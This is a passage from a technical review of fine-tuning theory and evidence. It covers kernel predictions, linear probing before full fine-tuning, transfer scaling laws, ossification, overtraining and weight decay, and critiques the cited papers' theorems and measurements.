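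The paper's theorem is also weaker than it first appears, because it compares a network trained with the penalty to a linear model trained without it. As the penalty grows, the network stays at its starting point while the linear model moves away, so the bound on the gap grows in proportion to training time rather than shrinking to zero.

The paper then asks whether the kernel can predict results before fine-tuning. Its measure is the condition number, the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, with $10^{-4}$ added to both. Computing it on 32 examples took 33 seconds for CoLA, against 187 seconds for fine-tuning. With one type of attention matrix trainable in three layers, the four tasks came out in the right order:

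| Task | Condition number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 | 73.3 |
| SST-2 | 451 | 83.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 39 | 88.2 |
| IMDb reviews | 9.6 | 89.5 |

Like the spectral measure that Sun and Raskutti applied to GPT-Neo, the condition number seems to rank tasks, though the evidence comes from only four tasks. It was little help in choosing which layers to train. On Yelp, four choices of layers and matrices had condition numbers from 39 to 4,167, but their accuracies differed by only 0.04 points.

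Kernel theory gives a reason to be cautious about the condition number, which depends on the inputs and the pretrained gradients but not on the target labels, and so contains no information about the residual. A task with a favorable spectrum would look good even if its residual lay in the worst directions. The theorem offered in support bounds only the training error, and the bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue. In the experiments this eigenvalue was nearly always close to zero, which makes the bound roughly equal to the error of a model that always outputs zero.

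### Training the output layer first

When the target task needs a new output layer, that layer usually starts at random values while the layers below it are already good. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows that training all layers at once can then damage the lower ones.

A two-layer linear model illustrates the problem. Suppose that pretraining has produced the single feature $x_1 + x_2$, that the target function is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and that the only target example is $(1,0)$ with label 2. Training only the output weight, which is known as linear probing, sets it to 2 and recovers the target exactly. If all the weights are trained instead, with the output weight starting at zero, the feature's second weight stays at 1 because the example's second input is zero. The feature's first weight grows from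 1 to 1.60, and the output weight grows to only 1.25. The resulting model fits the label, but its coefficients are $(2, 1.25)$ instead of $(2, 2)$. Training has changed the feature only along the training input, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion.

A kernel fixed at the start of training does not capture this effect. If the output weight starts at zero, the gradients of the feature's weights are also zero, so kernel regression gives the correct $(2,2)$. If the output weight starts at 1, kernel regression gives $(2, 1.5)$ and full training gives $(2, 1.41)$, so the fixed kernel reproduces most of the error from full training.

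Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of full fine-tuning for test inputs that vary in directions the target data do not cover. The bound holds throughout training, so early stopping cannot bring the error below it. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the error of linear probing on these inputs becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. On new inputs from the same distribution as the target data, fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are imperfect, because only fine-tuning can correct them.

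This suggests training the output layer first and then all layers. Kumar and colleagues compared all three methods on image classifiers, mostly ResNet-50, using six target datasets and ten test sets drawn from different distributions than the training images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Same distribution | Shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
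| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer, then all layers | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The size of the shift mattered, as the theory suggests. When the training images were sketches and the test images were photographs, clip art and paintings, training only the output layer (linear probing) scored 79.7%, against 55.5% for full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10.1, a near copy of CIFAR-10, linear probing scored 82.7% and full fine-tuning 92.3%. Choosing the stopping time and learning rate on the shifted test data raised the average for full fine-tuning to only 61.3%, below the 67.1% for linear probing tuned the same way.

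Direct evidence for the mechanism is more mixed. In the linear model, fine-tuning does not change the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data. On one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of images from the training distribution by 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. This 13% difference is in the predicted direction but small. Real shifted images overlap with the training images, which would shrink the difference. Training the output layer first reduced both movements by a factor of 17 or more.

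Why do the features move so little? Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, point to a second cause besides the smaller residual. If the network computes $V\phi(x) + b$, with features $\phi$ and an output layer $V$, its tangent kernel splits into two parts:

$$K(x,x') = \big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x') + 1\big) I + V J(x) J(x')^\top V^\top ,$$

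where $J$ is the derivative of the features with respect to the lower weights. The first part is the kernel of linear probing. The second comes from movement of the features and grows as the square of $V$. With a large $V$, a tiny movement of the features changes the output a lot, so training needs only a tiny movement. This is lazy training caused by scale.

Linear probing with the usual classification loss does make $V$ large. For RoBERTa-base on CB, an entailment task, the norm of $V$ rose by a factor of 26, from 0.95 to 24.8. The second part of the kernel grew by a factor of about 520, roughly the square of 26. Kernel regression reached 86.3% on test data with the kernel after linear probing, compared with 79.8% with the kernel before it. Tomihari and Sato also rescaled the output layer by hand before fine-tuning, and larger norms almost always gave smaller changes in the features. At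 equal norms, a trained output layer still gave smaller changes than a random one, so the norm and the training of the output layer both seem to reduce the changes.

The large norm makes the model overconfident. On RTE, the worst gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 percentage points, compared with 53 for ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points.

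These measurements support the idea that a small residual and a large output scale keep features close to their pretrained values. They don't establish that the original kernel describes fine-tuning under those conditions. Tomihari and Sato's analysis covers only one pass over the data. Malladi and colleagues also started from a trained output layer in their tests without prompts, and in those tests the kernel fell up to 16 points short of fine-tuning.

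### More source data for a fixed target task

Whether or not a fixed kernel fits, we can compare the theory's dependence on $n_S$ and $n_T$ with measurements. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, pretrained image models on computer-generated pictures and fine-tuned them on real ones. They propose that the target error is

$$L(n_S, n_T) = \delta\,\big(\gamma + n_S^{-\alpha}\big)\,n_T^{-\beta},$$

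where $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are fitted constants, unrelated to earlier uses of these letters. In preliminary runs with ResNet-50, the error levelled off as source data grew, but kept falling as a power of the target sample size at every level of pretraining.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.3$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $n_S = 10{,}000$. Ten times as much source data lowers the error by 34%, and an unlimited amount lowers it by 50%. Ten times as much target data also lowers it by 50%.

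The product form agrees with the kernel picture of fine-tuning as learning a residual. In Karakida and Akaho's formula with ample source data, the target-only error is multiplied by $2(1-\rho)$, and $\gamma$ plays the same role in the fitted law. Bounds for frozen features add a source term to a target term, so in those bounds more target data cannot remove the error left by pretraining. The agreement with the kernel picture is only approximate. In Karakida and Akaho's full formula, the benefit depends on the ratio of the source and target sample sizes, and a very small source sample does harm, whereas under the fitted law more source data always help.

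Mikami and colleagues support the law with a theorem about a wide two-layer network in the kernel regime. The target function is the source function plus an offset, and a penalty keeps fine-tuning near its start. They bound the error by

$$A_1\big(c_M + A_0\, n_S^{-\alpha}\big)\,n_T^{-\beta} + \varepsilon_M ,$$

and state informally that $c_M$ and $\varepsilon_M$ become arbitrarily small as the width $M$ grows. This can't be right without further conditions if the functions differ. With unlimited source data and a very wide network, the bound would vanish at any fixed $n_T$, although source data contain no information about the offset. A plateau that reflects the difference between the tasks should depend on the size of the offset.

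The theorem also assumes that fine-tuning starts from the source function, whereas in the experiments a new output layer replaces the old one. By Yang and Hu's result, source training in the kernel regime would then give no advantage. The law may well hold in these networks, but the theorem does not explain why.

The main experiments varied the source task, the model size and the variety of the rendered images. The target samples were 1% of each of three datasets (about 12,000 images for ImageNet, 1,000 for COCO and 200 for ADE20K). With $n_T$ fixed, the law reduces to $D n_S^{-\alpha} + C$, and the fitted curves followed the measured errors. These fits test how error depends on the amount of source data, but not the law's product form.

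*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses the same law to measure the "transfer gap" between two data distributions, which determines how much target data is needed when source data are unlimited. The fitted constants indicate whether to collect more target examples or extend pretraining.

### How much target data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, express the benefit of pretraining as an amount of target data. They pretrained transformers on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code and measured the loss. They then asked how much additional Python a randomly initialized model of the same size would need to reach that loss. With scarce target data, this "effective data transferred" followed

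$$D = k\, n_T^{\,a}\, N^{\,b},$$

where $n_T$ is the number of Python characters and $N$ the number of weights, not counting embeddings.

| Source data | $k$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a 40-million-weight model pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula puts $D$ at about 140 million characters, or 475 times the target data. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 from the measured curves, which suggests the fit is precise only to about a factor of two. With ten times as much Python, $D$ grows by a factor of only 1.5, and the formula's multiple falls to 72.

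The exponent $a$ helps distinguish between possible mechanisms. If the pretrained start leaves a smaller residual that is no smoother, it has the same effect as multiplying the target data by a constant, so $a$ would be 1. In the earlier example, a residual a tenth as large was worth ten times the data. If the residual is also smoother, error falls at a faster rate as target data increase, so $a$ would exceed 1. If the source data act as a fixed number of extra target examples, $a$ would be 0. The measured values are close to 0, and the smaller one is for the source data that resemble Python more.

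Text and code therefore don't seem to be equally similar in all components. The results fit better if the tasks agree in the easy components and differ in the others. Pretraining then saves the target data needed to learn the easy components, which is a roughly fixed amount, and does little for the rest. But useful pretrained features would produce a similar saving, and the measurements are consistent with both explanations. Hernandez and colleagues also didn't vary the amount of source data, so they can't tell whether more text would have raised $D$.

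Infinite-width theory has no equivalent of the factor $N^{0.38}$ because its predictions don't depend on the number of weights. In the measurements, a model ten times as large gets 2.4 times as much effective data from pretraining. When Python training data was scarce, increasing model size soon stopped helping models trained from scratch but continued to help pretrained ones.

Pretraining harmed the smallest models when target data were plentiful. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models of around 1 million weights reached a lower loss when trained from scratch. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size could use well. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. It contradicts the theory for linear regression, in which the starting point stops mattering once the data determine every coefficient. Pretraining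 can also do harm in Karakida and Akaho's model, but there the errors with and without pretraining both fall to zero as target data grow. A more likely explanation is that pretraining leaves small networks with gradients from which they learn badly, as in Zhang and Liang's test with boundary conditions. However, Hernandez and colleagues tuned their settings for training on text from scratch and did not check whether better tuning would remove the effect.

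### When loss and usefulness disagree

The theory predicts squared error or a similar loss, but developers often care about another measure. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 model for translation from many stages of its pretraining. They recorded the loss on the translation task and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations.

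They define an alignment score from the shares $p$ and $p'$ of the source data that are in the language to translate from and the language to translate into:

$$p\,p' + 0.7\,p + 0.8\,p' .$$

For translation from English to French, source data that are half English and half French score 1, and English alone scores 0.7. With the mixed data, more pretraining improved both the loss and BLEU, and BLEU followed $(\log (A\, n_S^{\alpha}))^{\beta}$ with three fitted constants. With English alone and a relatively small target dataset, the loss still fell steadily as $E + A/n_S^{\alpha}$, but BLEU fluctuated and sometimes got worse.

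The loss curves support the general prediction that adding source data reduces the loss by smaller and smaller amounts as it approaches a floor. They have the same form as Mikami and colleagues' law with $n_T$ fixed. Pretraining brought little or no gain in translation quality when the translation dataset was already large, which is also consistent with the theory. The theory does not cover the fall in BLEU, since a lower loss does not guarantee better whole translations. The experiment also cannot isolate the kind of shift involved, because a model pretrained on English alone has seen no French inputs, has learned no function that produces French, and may lack features for it.

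### Longer pretraining, worse start

A source model can improve on its own task while becoming a worse starting point for a new one. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*). Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on one instruction dataset, it scored up to 3% lower than the other on instruction following and about 2% lower on general benchmarks, back to the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

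The effect did not appear in every test. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining continued to improve the target score, though some other abilities declined more. They saw no such harm in 7-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, against 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger models may not have trained for long enough.

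The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in each run. They then fine-tuned the 30-million-weight models on six tasks, with the learning rate tuned for each target. Very long pretraining eventually raised the target loss on two of the tasks, and it raised the source loss after fine-tuning on four of them.

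They attribute the harm to growing sensitivity. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights raised the source loss more after longer pretraining. Their theory explains this with a two-layer linear network that learns the singular values $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$ of a $d \times d$ source matrix one at a time. If noise of variance $\gamma^2$ is added to every weight, learning the $n$-th singular value changes the expected source loss by

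$$-\sigma_n^2 + 2d\gamma^2\sigma_n .$$

The first term is the error removed. The second is the added sensitivity to noise, because noise in one layer now passes through larger weights in the other. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, learning a singular value of 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, but learning one of 0.3 raises it by 0.06.

The same model explains forgetting in fine-tuning, but not higher target error. Suppose the next singular value is 1 in the source task and 3 in the target task. If pretraining stops before the model learns this value, it stays at zero throughout fine-tuning and adds 1 to the source loss and 9 to the target loss. If pretraining continues until the model learns it, fine-tuning moves it from 1 to 3, so it adds 4 to the source loss and nothing to the target loss. Longer pretraining therefore makes the fine-tuned model worse on the source task but better on the target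 task. Accordingly, the paper's theorems concern only the source loss, except that they also show that penalizing distance from the pretrained starting point reduces forgetting but worsens performance on the target task.

The higher target loss needs a further explanation, and Springer and colleagues suggest the learning rate. A more sensitive network needs smaller steps, which may be too small for the target task. This fits the Hessian-based bound described earlier, in which the same movement raises the loss more when the loss curves more sharply. With a fixed kernel, continued pretraining could also do harm if it moved the source function away from the target function. The noise experiments support the sensitivity explanation because they involve no target task, but they don't rule out a contribution from model shift.

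### Weight decay during pretraining

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) find a similar conflict in choosing weight decay. They pretrained language models with different amounts of weight decay and fine-tuned each on six sets of reasoning problems. The table compares the best weight decay values among those tested.

| Model | Tokens per weight | Best for source loss | Best after fine-tuning |
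|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the pretraining weight decay that gave the best starting point for the new task was 1.7 to 3 times the value that gave the best source model. In the fifth case it was at least as high as that value. It was above the usual default of 0.1 in all five.

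The direction of this effect matches Hedges's prediction for partly aligned tasks, where a source model's coefficients are too large for the target. But weight decay changes several things. Han and colleagues found that it constrained the attention matrices, reduced overfitting to the source data and made classes easier to separate linearly in the network's representations. The last is a change in features, which Hedges's linear model cannot produce. Weight decay also changes the effective step size of AdamW, the optimizer they used.

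Springer and colleagues' linear model suggests another possible cause, which is sensitivity to changes in the weights. In that model, noise adds a loss of $d\gamma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay keeps small. More weight decay would then make a network less sensitive to changes during fine-tuning, even if its source loss is slightly higher. The explanations based on scale, features and sensitivity all predict that the optimal weight decay is higher for the target task, so the position of the optimum cannot distinguish between them.
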